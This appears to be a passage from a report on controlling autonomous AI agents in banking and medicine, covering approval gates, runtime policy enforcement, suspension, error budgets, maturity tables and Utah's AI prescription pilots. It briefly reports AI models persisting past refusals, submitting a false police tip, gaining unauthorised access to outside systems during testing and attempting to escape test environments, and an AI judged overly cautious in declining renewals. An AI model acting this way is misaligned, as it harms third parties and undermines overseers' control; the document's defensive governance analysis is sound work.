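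Neither side's evidence is conclusive. Anthropic's experiment compared people with a model, which can also be wrong, rather than with a fixed limit. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Citigroup's hard blocks were reliable but did not stop the whole order, and a person had to cancel the rest after $1.4 billion of shares had been sold.

The choice between human approval and fixed limits depends mainly on whether the firm can describe the harm in advance. A fixed limit is clearly better than a tired clerk at stopping harms the firm can describe, such as an excessive amount, a forbidden recipient or too many payments in an hour. A person has to judge the important cases when the harm can't be fully described, as with an undeserved refund or an unfair rejection. Limits should come first because they reduce the number of requests that people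 have to judge.

The firm should set the limits itself instead of leaving them to each employee. A third group in Yan's study wrote their own rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They mostly postponed their decisions, choosing "ask me" for 81% of the rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, the lowest share of the three, although some of those actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

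### The maturity these controls require

An organisation needs at least medium governance maturity in the area where the agent works. Its approvers need training on the agent's typical mistakes and enough knowledge of the job to recognise them. For example, a new clerk who has never handled a dispute can't usefully approve the agent's handling of one.

Escalation also has to work outside office hours. If a request gets no answer in 15 minutes, it might go to a named deputy, then expire if the deputy doesn't answer either. The bank should send a test request on a Sunday evening and check that the agent does nothing while it waits.

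Someone also has to read the logs and compare approvals with later complaints and reversals. IMDA suggests looking for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', and Yu and colleagues suggest a second check when one person approves many requests in a row. Otherwise, the bank can't estimate how often its reviewers catch problems or tell whether its selection rule misses harmful requests. A bank that can't yet do this should have the agent recommend credits and let the clerk issue them.

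## Controls for agents that act on their own

Suppose a bank lets an agent pay suppliers' invoices by itself, at 20 a minute and about $500 each. A clerk can't review a payment every three seconds, so software outside the model has to block forbidden payments, while people monitor the agent, stop it when something goes wrong and repair the damage. Unless stated otherwise, the controls below are recommendations, not legal requirements.

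### Loss before the agent stops

The bank can estimate how much a faulty agent would cost it:

loss before stop = actions per minute × loss per action × minutes to detect and stop

If an agent that makes 20 payments a minute, at $500 each, starts paying the wrong accounts and the bank takes 15 minutes to notice and stop it, the loss is 20 × $500 × 15, or $150,000. Different controls lower the number of payments per minute, the size of each payment, and the time it takes to stop the agent.

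| Factor | Controls that lower it | Example | Loss before stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | Rate limits, runtime enforcement | 5 payments a minute | $37,500 |
| Loss per action | Payment caps, delays, recall of payments | $200 a payment | $60,000 |
| Minutes to detect and stop | Alerts, automatic suspension, short-lived credentials, a rehearsed fallback | 1 minute | $10,000 |

Together, the three changes would reduce the loss to $1,000, but a rate limit also slows correct payments and a cap sends larger invoices back to a clerk.

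The formula assumes that every payment is wrong and the bank recovers nothing. A partial fault loses money more slowly but is harder to notice. If only 5% of payments were wrong, the bank would lose $500 a minute instead of $10,000. But if nobody noticed for ten hours, the total would be $300,000, twice the loss from the complete failure.

### How long failures go unnoticed

Fifteen minutes may be optimistic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions the company's models took on real websites, with what the company considers minimal real-world impact. One model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*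 (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached investigators. The delay of more than two months covers both detection and reporting, so Anthropic may have noticed the tip some time before it told the police.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes another failure that took longer to find. It happened in January, and Anthropic discovered it in August, after an earlier search had missed it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. A first filter flagged 9.2 million, and its own model Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 years of full-time work.

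Both incidents happened during testing, and a bank might notice wrong payments sooner because unpaid suppliers complain. But a complete log doesn't speed up detection unless a person or software reviews it promptly.

### Rules outside the model

Written instructions are a weak control because a model can misinterpret them or follow an attacker's instructions instead. Written instructions can also have gaps. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

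Runtime enforcement can close such gaps by refusing anything that no rule permits. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called AgenticRei that enforces deontic policies, which are rules about permissions, prohibitions and duties. The software intercepts each tool call or message to another agent and reduces it to who is acting, what the action is and what it affects. A separate program compares this with the written rules. It permits the action, prohibits it, or denies it by default if no rule applies or the program fails. The model has no part in the decision. The software also records which rule applied and which version of the policy was in force.

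One of their example policies governs a payments agent with four rules:

- The agent must not make a high-value payment on its own.
- It may make the payment if it presents an approval from the treasury authority named in the policy.
- It must then file a Currency Transaction Report with FinCEN, the US financial-crime agency, within 15 days.
- It need not file the report if the other party belongs to an exempt class.

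Two priority rules settle conflicts, so that an approval overrides the prohibition and an exemption overrides the duty to report.

Suppose the bank defines high-value as anything over $50,000, and the agent tries to pay $80,000 without approval. The software labels the payment as high-value, finds the rule that prohibits it without approval, and blocks it. A treasury officer then approves the payment and the agent tries again. The software checks that the approval came from the named authority, lets the payment through and records that the agent must report it by a deadline. It can't make the agent file the report, but it can alert someone if the deadline passes without one.

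The policy as printed has some mistakes. No rule permits ordinary payments, so the agent would need treasury approval for a $40 invoice. The duty to report applies to every approved payment, not just those above the legal threshold. US law requires these reports for cash transactions over $10,000, so an electronic payment would not normally need one. These mistakes are easy to fix in an illustration, but software that reliably enforces a policy will also enforce its mistakes. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that writing policies takes expertise in both governance and logic, and that their policy language lacks a tool for finding conflicts in advance.

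The paper measures only the software's speed, not how many harmful actions it would stop in practice. Each decision took less than 10 milliseconds on a single machine, which is negligible for an agent that makes a payment every three seconds. The prototype simulated credential checks by matching the issuer's name instead of verifying a signature.

There is still a strong case for this kind of enforcement where the bank can write a precise rule and every route to the action passes through the software. The enforcement doesn't stop an agent from making a permitted payment for a bad reason, such as sending $500 to a fraudulent supplier. The example policy also applies to each payment separately, so an agent could split $80,000 into 160 payments of $500 and send them all in eight minutes.

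If the $50,000 threshold is part of the policy, the bank also can't raise it without leaving a record, and it can require a senior person to authorise the change. This helps prevent a problem that Joshi and colleagues describe, in which firms relax confirmation requirements little by little until an agent with a lot of authority still has controls designed for a cautious pilot project.

### Credentials, limits and alerts

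A short-lived credential expires after a few minutes, and a separate service renews it only while the agent is allowed to run. If someone steals a ten-minute credential, they can use it for ten minutes at most. But if the bank can stop the agent only by refusing renewal, the agent could make another 200 payments, worth $100,000, before the credential expires. Telukunta and colleagues recommend checking credentials on every call, which lets the bank cut off access immediately. Short lifetimes are still a useful backup in case a system skips the check.

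Telukunta and colleagues also recommend enforcing limits on spending, computing use and running time at the gateway between the agent and other systems. For the payments agent, a limit on the total would catch the split payment whose parts each pass a separate check. They would also limit the number of attempts, so that a person or a simpler process takes over if the agent keeps trying without getting closer to a safe result.

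Limits on attempts matter because an agent may try to get around a refusal. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to this persistence. Telukunta and colleagues add that a record of failed attempts in the agent's working context can lead to bursts of retries, and they suggest trimming that record. The bank should keep its own full record and treat repeated refusals as a warning. For example, it could suspend the agent after ten refused payments in a minute.

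Anomaly alerts compare an agent's recent behaviour with normal behaviour. For the payments agent, useful signals include the total paid to each supplier, the share of new payees and the number of refused requests. Telukunta and colleagues suggest others, such as how far the agent's current plan has drifted from its task. They recommend combining several signals, because each is unreliable alone, and increasing human review when the combined estimate is uncertain.

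When the bank sets the threshold for an alert, it has to consider how many false alarms its staff can handle. At 20 payments a minute, the agent makes 28,800 a day. An alert that wrongly flags 1% of them produces 288 false alarms a day, which staff would probably start to ignore. One that wrongly flags 0.1% produces about 29 but may miss more real faults.

### Automatic suspension and fallback

With automatic suspension, software stops the agent without waiting for a person, much as exchanges halt trading and protective equipment disconnects part of a power grid. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a version for the company's own tests. A classifier checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

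Suspending the payments agent would also require revoking its credentials, canceling queued payments and preserving the logs. Each interrupted payment must end in a safe state. If money has left one account but the ledger doesn't show it, the software must finish or reverse the transaction, or the suspension will cause an error.

Clear breaches, such as a payment to a blocked account, should suspend the agent, while ambiguous signals should alert a person. The balance between the two depends on how much harm a mistaken suspension would do. A false alarm on the payments agent might delay payments to suppliers by an hour. At a hospital, suspending an agent that routes urgent test results could harm patients, unless something else immediately takes over the routing.

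The fallback's capacity therefore matters. If a clerk takes three minutes to pay an invoice, replacing the payments agent completely would take 60 clerks. The bank is unlikely to keep 60 clerks in reserve, so it needs to decide in advance which payments can wait. If 5% of the invoices are urgent, three clerks can pay those by hand. A fixed program might also pay a few long-standing suppliers.

Telukunta and colleagues recommend testing these arrangements with drills that shut down agents, feed them corrupted tool responses or simulate a spreading failure. The bank should time each drill from the start of the fault until the last payment stops, and use the result in the exposure formula. A working fallback probably shortens that time too, because staff will stop an agent sooner if they know the work can continue.

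### Testing before and after changes

People who did not build the agent should test it before it first runs and again after every significant change. This includes significant changes to its prompts or the data it retrieves, which can alter an AI system's behaviour even if the model stays the same (Morgan, 2026). Morgan proposes keeping the model version, data, settings, rules and test results together in one versioned record, with thresholds that trigger human intervention or a return to an earlier version. The proposal is conceptual and includes no measurements, but a bank needs a record of this kind to know whether the agent now making payments is the one it tested.

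Testing can itself cause harm. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. The models then gained unauthorised access to outside systems, although the testers had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. A bank should therefore use technical controls to isolate its test environment from live systems, and confirm that the isolation works before testing an agent.

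After a change, the bank can start by giving the new version 1% of payments, or one every five minutes. If the bank then took 15 minutes to detect and stop a complete failure, it would lose about $1,500 instead of $150,000.

### What people can monitor

Human monitoring has limits that better dashboards will not remove. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained several of them in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plant operators. The central irony is that as automation advances, the human contribution matters more, but the job gives people less practice at making it.

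Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens, according to experiments from 1950 that Bainbridge cites in a passage quoted in the blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020). An automatic alarm therefore has to watch for rare faults, but Bainbridge then asks who will notice if the alarm fails. A bank can partly solve this problem by sending a harmless fake fault through the alarm every day.

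People are also too slow to check a fast system's decisions one by one, so they can only judge whether its overall results look acceptable. They need time to take over, too. Bainbridge describes plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time the payments agent would make 300 to 600 payments. Whoever monitors it should therefore stop it first and diagnose the fault afterwards. They need authority to stop it without asking a manager, and should face no penalty for a reasonable false alarm.

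The skills needed to take over fade without use. Bainbridge notes that experienced operators can correct a process with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones tend to overshoot. After a long period of only monitoring, she writes, an experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one". *AI and the ironies of automation* applies this line to people who check language models. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates a related point, that unskilled monitors don't know what to look for. Losing skill can therefore delay detection as well as repair.

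It is unclear how much skill people lose when they monitor AI agents. The closest evidence comes from the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies, which have conflicting results on whether doctors lost skill. Those doctors still did every procedure themselves. People who only watch an agent get less practice, so they could plausibly lose more skill.

A bank can limit the problem by keeping monitoring shifts short and having the same staff process some invoices by hand every week. Telukunta and colleagues also recommend measuring how quickly people respond to alerts and sending the most severe ones straight to the accountable executive. Each manager an alert has to pass through first adds to the minutes in the formula.

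### Error budgets

The bank can automatically reduce the payments agent's autonomy as the agent uses up its error budget, which is the number of errors the bank will tolerate. With the same 99.5% target as the dispute agent, the budget is 50 errors per 10,000 payments.

Telukunta and colleagues would count breaches of policy, actions outside the agent's task and cost overruns as errors too. They require only that autonomy never rises as the remaining budget falls, so the bank has to choose the steps. It might choose these:

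| Errors so far | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0 to 24 | Pay up to $500 without approval |
| 25 to 39 | Pay up to $200 without approval |
| 40 to 49 | Pay only after approval |
| 50 or more | Recommend payments, while people investigate |

The agent also has to slow down when it loses autonomy. If each approval takes 90 seconds, an agent making 20 payments a minute would need 30 people reviewing constantly.

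Error budgets suit gradual deterioration better than sudden failure. If every payment went wrong, the agent would make 50 errors in two and a half minutes, probably before anyone had counted them, so the bank still needs automatic suspension to handle sudden failures.

The budget also covers only the errors that the bank finds, so poor detection makes an agent look safer than it is. Random audits help the bank estimate the total. If auditors check 200 of the 10,000 payments and find two errors, the best estimate is 100 errors, twice the budget. With such a small sample, though, the true number could plausibly be from about 12 to 360. A simple count also gives a wrong payment of $5 the same weight as one of $500, so the bank should give costly errors more weight.

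Telukunta and colleagues would also let an agent's autonomy expand while plenty of its error budget remains. It seems safer to automate only reductions and have a person approve any increase, since a month with few reported errors may mean that the agent improved or that nobody found its mistakes. The researchers present linking autonomy to error budgets as new, and they did not test whether it reduces harm.

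### Groups of agents

Controls on each agent don't fully control a group. Ten agents that can each pay out $20,000 a day can together pay out $200,000, so the bank also needs a shared limit. Agents can also affect one another through messages, databases and tools. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents, from 45 among ten agents to 780 among forty.

Telukunta and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which one agent mistakes a harmless login for a stolen account and records the login as a theft in a shared database. Other agents respond to the entry by locking accounts and disconnecting devices. Staff receive thousands of alerts that each look plausible, while the dashboards show every agent working normally. A limit on each agent might not stop this, because no single agent has to do anything unusual.

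One measure of the danger is *k*, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If *k* is 0.5, one initial failure leads to an average of two in total, including itself. If *k* is 0.9, the average is ten. At 1 or above, failures can keep spreading until something stops them or there is nothing left to affect. The target is to keep *k* below 1 even at the busiest times. A bank could estimate *k* by planting an error in a test copy of the whole group of agents and replaying real work, though the result would depend on which error it planted.

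Several controls can lower *k*. Labels on shared information can show which agent wrote it, and expiry dates can keep old mistakes from circulating. Dividing agents into separate groups, with software that can cut the connections between them, limits how far a failure spreads. Using different underlying models for critical steps makes it less likely that all the agents will make the same mistake, but the bank then has more models to test.

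A bank with two unconnected agents can leave most of these controls for later, but it should still list any database, mailbox or tool that its agents share. Telukunta and colleagues propose blocking the release of any agent with an undeclared connection, a rule that is much easier to enforce while the bank has only a few agents.

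## Matching an agent's autonomy to the organisation's maturity

The argument that an organisation's governance maturity should limit what its agents do alone has three premises:

1. The more autonomy an agent has, the stronger its controls need to be.
2. A control reduces risk only if the organisation can operate it.
3. Governance maturity measures how reliably an organisation can operate its controls.

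If all three are true, an organisation's maturity should set an autonomy limit, the highest level of autonomy it allows for a given kind of task. For example, a bank that can't respond to alerts on Sundays shouldn't let an agent pay suppliers by itself then.

Bain holds roughly this view, but the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) supports only parts of it. The paper describes "progressive governance", in which oversight increases with an agent's autonomy, its authority and the complexity of its setting. Every agent gets a baseline of controls that includes least privilege, testing, logs and a manual fallback. For more demanding agents, real-time analysis replaces basic logging, and predictive models replace static risk checklists. But the level of oversight depends on the agent, and the framework has no separate scale for whether the firm can run the controls.

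A follow-up playbook, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), comes closer to the full argument. It advises organisations at an early stage of adoption to start with work where errors have minor consequences and people can reverse them. Its organisational readiness check covers shared definitions, decision rights and who can approve a release. However, the advice on early use limits the consequences of errors rather than the agent's autonomy, so an inexperienced firm could follow it and still let an agent sort complaints by itself. Both documents are voluntary.

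### Testing the premises

All else being equal, agents with more autonomy need stronger controls. The consultancy Gartner makes a similar recommendation in a four-level scheme reported by IT-Online. Agents that only read need usage logs and limits on data access. Agents that advise also need accuracy tests and trained users, and those that act with approval need audit trails and incident procedures. Agents that act alone need continuous monitoring, fast rollback and software that halts them when they cross a threshold.

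The claim is less reliable for comparing different agents, because how strict the controls should be also depends on each agent's authority and the consequences of its actions. An autonomy limit therefore has to account for both.

The claim that a control works only if the organisation can operate it also seems right. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) applies a version of it to the medical company Nolla Health, requiring the company to have the expertise, money and capability to use its AI responsibly, and an effective plan for monitoring it.

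Some controls need much less human attention than others. A $200 cap on credits works unsupervised, provided it is set correctly and applies to every payment, while an approval gate needs a competent person to review each request. A firm with weak governance should therefore rely mostly on controls that work unattended, such as read-only credentials and hard limits.

There is little direct evidence that agents cause less harm at better-governed firms. Bousetouane tested a readiness index that includes governance by varying the agent's field, its capability and the quality of its instructions and data, but did not compare well-governed firms with badly governed ones.

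The claim that maturity measures the ability to operate controls is the weakest of the three. An organisation can be at the top of one maturity scale and the bottom of another, like the hospital with an untested stop button in the earlier example.

Even if every premise were true, the argument would set only an upper limit on autonomy. A well-run bank might still keep an agent at low autonomy because the agent is unreliable or the savings are too small.

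### Objections and replies

The lack of validated maturity grades is a good reason not to write a rule such as "Level 3 firms may use autonomous agents", but a weaker reason to ignore maturity. The bank can test whether it can operate each control that an agent needs, and base its decision on the weakest result. The ML Test Score, a checklist for machine-learning systems that Naik and colleagues describe, is a precedent for this approach. Its final score is the lowest of four section scores, and a test earns half credit if someone runs it by hand and full credit if it is automated.

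The way an agent is used determines what the World Economic Forum calls inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards. Residual risk, which remains after safeguards, also depends on the firm that operates them. Suppose two banks run the same agent, and it attempts 100 harmful credits a year at each. If one bank's controls stop 90 and the other's stop 50, customers of the second bank suffer five times as many harmful credits. Both banks should put the agent in the same risk tier, but the second should give it less autonomy.

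Small firms can also buy controls. A vendor may provide better enforcement software and round-the-clock monitoring than a clinic with ten employees could build. Bought controls should count towards the clinic's maturity if they work in its own systems. But the clinic still has to decide what the agent may do, act on alerts and treat patients when the agent is off. Before relying on the vendor, the clinic should stage a fault and time how long the vendor takes to stop the agent and reach somebody at the clinic. If the vendor also sells the agent, the clinic needs an independent check, because the vendor has a reason to understate its own failures.

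Supervisors often expect less elaborate governance from small firms, as US bank guidance does. This proportionality is compatible with restricting agents' autonomy at firms with weak governance, because small firms are not necessarily immature. A clinic with three agents may know exactly what each one does and be able to stop it within a minute, with only a few pages of documentation. Proportionality can reduce the clinic's paperwork, but a wrong prescription harms a patient as much there as at a large hospital. If the clinic can't operate the controls for an autonomous agent, it should use a simpler agent.

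A more practical objection is that staff may evade a strict limit. Gartner warns that excessive controls on simple agents slow work and encourage employees to build their own agents unofficially. The firm would then have less control than before. It can reduce this risk by making approval easy for low-autonomy agents. The World Economic Forum's playbook recommends moving homemade agents into the formal process once they connect to company systems, spread across teams or do anything consequential.

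### What low maturity implies

An approval gate needs at least medium maturity, because somebody has to train and test the approvers, cover for them out of hours and read the logs. A firm with weak controls therefore can't compensate for them by having a person approve everything.

A firm with low maturity should instead remove the agent's ability to act, as with the dispute agent that only recommends credits. The clerk may still accept bad advice, but the agent can't work faster than she does or try another route after a refusal. If she doesn't have time to review the advice, or couldn't recognise a mistake in it, the bank shouldn't use the agent.

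This is a problem for firms that want to improve, because they can't show that an approval gate works if they never run one. They can solve it with a rehearsal in which the agent sends its requests to the gate and approvers decide on them, but the software discards every approved request and a clerk issues the credit by hand. The bank can add known errors, measure how many the approvers catch, and send a test request on a Sunday. The playbook supports learning on real work at this stage, with examples of correct outcomes that everyone agrees on.

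### A table of maturity and autonomy

The table below is a synthesis and does not appear in any of the frameworks cited here. It assumes that a mistake would have moderate consequences and that the organisation has graded its maturity for the particular area where the agent works.

| Maturity | Low autonomy | Medium autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Allow with read-only access, a qualified reviewer, a log and an off switch | Refuse, but rehearse the approval gate | Refuse |
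| Medium | Allow, and measure how many errors reviewers catch | Allow with hard limits, approval for irreversible actions, tested rollback and out-of-hours cover | Refuse until the firm has successfully drilled its stop and fallback |
| High | Allow, with seeded errors and independent audits | Allow with wider limits, review of selected requests and random checks on the rest | Allow with runtime enforcement, automatic suspension, monitored alerts and a rehearsed fallback |

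Two cells change when a task has high consequences. In the cell where maturity and autonomy are both low, "allow" becomes "refuse". For example, a hospital that has never measured whether its pharmacist catches wrong doses shouldn't use an agent to draft doses. Once it has measured this and added a check by a second pharmacist, its maturity for that task is no longer low.

Where both maturity and autonomy are high, the agent needs a person's approval before each high-consequence action but can do its other work alone. If waiting for approval would be dangerous, a simple program with fixed rules is usually better than an agent. The cell for medium maturity and medium autonomy stays the same because it already requires approval for irreversible actions.

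Some cells are better supported than others. Gartner's scheme and guidance from Singapore's IMDA support most of the controls in the cells that allow an agent, although both link those controls to the agent rather than to the firm's maturity. The playbook's advice on early adoption partly supports starting immature firms at low autonomy. Bain's general principle supports refusing an agent in some cells, but where to draw the boundaries is a judgement. The refusal at medium maturity and high autonomy is the most debatable, because it is based mainly on practitioners' experience that untested stop mechanisms fail.

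The changes for high-consequence cases have somewhat better support. The World Economic Forum recommends human approval in high-risk or less predictable settings. Utah's Office of AI Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the state is less willing to test an AI system if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

An organisation can also be in different rows at different times. If the bank has a trained team on weekdays but nobody answering alerts at weekends, its dispute agent could issue small credits during the week and only recommend them from Friday evening to Monday. Software should make the switch, since a busy employee might forget.

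### Raising autonomy in stages

A firm can supervise an agent closely at first and reduce supervision as evidence accumulates. The playbook recommends setting the conditions for each increase in autonomy before deployment, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. Each increase should depend on both the agent's record and the firm's ability to operate the next set of controls. For example, a firm that has never tested the stop button shouldn't let an agent make payments without approval, even if the agent has a perfect record of approved payments.

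Utah is trying a staged approach in medicine. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a state-authorised pilot in which its AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot is limited to adults and excludes severe acne and oral drugs. The system uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose from treatments that people approved in advance.

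A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For up to 500 more patients, the AI then issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

Accounts of the physician reviews differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage and daily reviews in the second. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes Nolla as saying that two physicians independently approve each early prescription, that reviews in the second stage happen at least weekly, and that the final sample is 10% each month. The last stage also includes a review of every case with a side effect or an escalation to a physician. A repeated mistake has more time to reach other patients between weekly reviews than between daily ones.

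ABC News reports that the first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of AI Policy says a pilot that misses a benchmark stops advancing.

In this report's terms, the first stage is medium autonomy because a person approves every action. The later stages are arguably still medium because the AI is limited to a short list of permitted treatments, but they move closer to high autonomy as physicians review less.

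With only 100 patients, the 95% agreement target is imprecise. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. If the true rate is exactly 96% and each patient gets one decision, the system would still fall below 95% about one time in five by chance, and a worse system with a true rate of 92% would pass about as often.

The result also depends on what counts as agreement. Doctronic, another company in Utah's programme, uses AI to recommend renewals of existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of its recommended renewals. In 97% of cases, either the first physician or a second one considered renewal appropriate. Only the second figure would meet Nolla's target. Counting a recommendation as correct if either physician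 agrees seems too generous for deciding when to remove the physicians, though some disagreement between doctors is normal.

Seven months into its pilot, Doctronic was still in the first stage, in which a physician approves every renewal. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused, partly because physicians were still reviewing every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a reasonable answer for the first stage, but it doesn't settle whether the AI should later renew prescriptions alone.

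Utah's agreement with Nolla waives specific state requirements for 12 months and is not an endorsement. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that a state can't waive federal rules, so the system may still need federal review as a medical device.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent handles *n* independent cases without a failure. If the true chance of failure in each case is *p*, the probability of this clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

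*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or approximately 3/*n* when *n* is large

After 100 cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. If the true rate were above 3%, fewer than one in 20 runs of 100 cases would be free of failures. After 500 cases without a failure, the bound is 0.6%.

| Clean cases | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this would allow in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
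| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for mild skin irritation from an acne cream, but not for a fatal overdose. A hospital that wanted to rule out a fatal error rate above one in 10,000 would need 30,000 cases without a fatal error, which could take years to collect. This is another reason to keep requiring a person's approval for high-consequence actions, even at a mature organisation.

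The calculation is also easy to misapply to the Utah pilot. During the first 100 cases, a physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. An absence of serious adverse events would therefore show that the AI and the physicians are reasonably safe together, but not how safe the AI would be alone. The rate at which physicians disagreed with the AI is better evidence of that, and the target allows five disagreements in 100. With exactly five, the upper bound on the true disagreement rate is about 10%, although many disagreements would be harmless.

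The formula also includes only the failures that reviewers notice. If they detect 60% of failures, the bound after 100 apparently clean cases rises from 3% to about 5%. Some side effects may appear only after the review. The reviewers' independence also matters, and Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. The Utah Office of AI Policy says it verifies the key figures companies report, which should help.

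Cases may not be independent or representative. If only five of the first 100 patients have dark skin, an error-free record leaves an upper bound of about 45% on the error rate for that group, so the AI could misjudge their photographs quite often without this showing in the overall result.

Utah has already changed one pilot in a way that reduces this problem. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes Doctronic's original plan, in which physicians would review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Doctronic's system covers 191 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average little more than one per drug. Under the revised agreement, each group of medications needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance. If those 250 contained no errors, the bound would be 1.2% for each group, though rarely prescribed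 drugs within a group could still go almost untested.

Finally, sampling can miss uncommon errors after the agent has been given more autonomy. If the AI makes five serious mistakes in a month and a physician reviews a random 10% of its prescriptions, there is a 59% chance that the sample includes none of them. Reviewing every reported side effect would catch some of the mistakes, but only after the patient was harmed.

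### When to lower autonomy

Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or retire autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered only after incidents in live use. This is a forecast from a firm that sells advice on the problem. A high rate of demotion wouldn't necessarily be bad, since it could mean that firms were willing to correct their mistakes. The more worrying part of the forecast is that firms would need an incident to find the gaps.

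A firm can avoid some of this by deciding in advance when to reduce an agent's autonomy. Under the playbook, firms should keep a record of incidents, changes and signs of drift for each deployment, and define what triggers a new authorisation. The responses below are suggestions.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Before restoring autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | Stop the affected action, or the whole agent if the cause is unclear | Find the cause and test the correction |
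| Model update | Require approval again, or give the new version a small share of the work | Collect new evidence on the updated version |
| New tool or type of case | Keep the new action at low autonomy | Build a separate record for it |
| Drift | Tighten limits and review more cases | Find out whether the agent or its work has changed |
| Loss of a control or key person | Reduce autonomy to what the remaining controls can support | Replace the control or person and repeat the drill |

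After an incident, a firm can sometimes restrict an agent instead of stopping it completely. If the dispute agent sends letters to wrong addresses, the bank can remove its access to the mail system and let it continue recommending credits. If nobody knows whether the fault came from the agent or from the customer database, stopping the agent completely is safer.

A model update weakens the earlier evidence because that evidence came from a different version of the agent, and even a small adjustment can matter. Physicians considered Doctronic's AI "overly cautious" in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, and a founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. The tuned version would approve cases that the old version would have sent to a physician, so the old version's approvals would provide almost no evidence about them. The firm should review those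 cases separately instead of adding them to the earlier total.

Updates and security flaws can also affect several agents at once. The World Economic Forum points out that many agents in an organisation may share one underlying model, so staff need to be able to find every affected agent in the inventory.

A new tool changes an agent's authority even if its instructions stay the same. An agent that gains access to email can send confidential data to strangers, and its clean record of issuing card credits is irrelevant to that risk. The playbook recommends that firms list every connection made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools, and the conditions for revoking each one.

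Drift is a gradual change in an agent's behaviour or in the cases it receives, and it can happen without anyone altering the agent. For instance, fraudsters may change their methods, so that a dispute agent misjudges cases it used to get right. A bank that checks only a small sample of decisions will be slow to notice. Suppose reviewers normally agree with 96% of an agent's decisions, and the bank checks 50 a week. If it investigates whenever reviewers disagree with at least five, it will have a false alarm in about one week in 20. If agreement then falls to 90%, the bank has a 57% chance of noticing in any one week and an 81% chance within two weeks. Checking more cases would improve these odds but require more reviewers.

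A bank can easily overlook the loss of a control because the agent itself hasn't changed. If the only engineer who understands the stop mechanism resigns, the bank's maturity in that area has fallen, and it should lower the agent's autonomy limit. The World Economic Forum recommends automatically reducing an AI personal assistant's permissions after anomalies or policy breaches. A bank could do the same when an alert goes unanswered or a scheduled drill doesn't take place.

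## Rules and frameworks that apply in every sector

A firm can set its own limits on agents' autonomy, but the law may still require some controls. Of the main texts that apply across sectors, only the EU AI Act is binding. Singapore's framework for agents, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and the standards ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 are voluntary.

### How a use becomes high-risk in the EU

The EU AI Act's human oversight duties cover only high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment. A system can also be high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring.

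| Use | Entry | What it covers | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Annex III, point 5(b) | Assessing people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, except to detect fraud | 2 December 2027 |
| Insurance | Annex III, point 5(c) | Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
| Electricity | Annex III, point 2 | Safety components in the supply of electricity | 2 December 2027 |
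| Medical devices | Annex I, Section A | Devices that need third-party assessment, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

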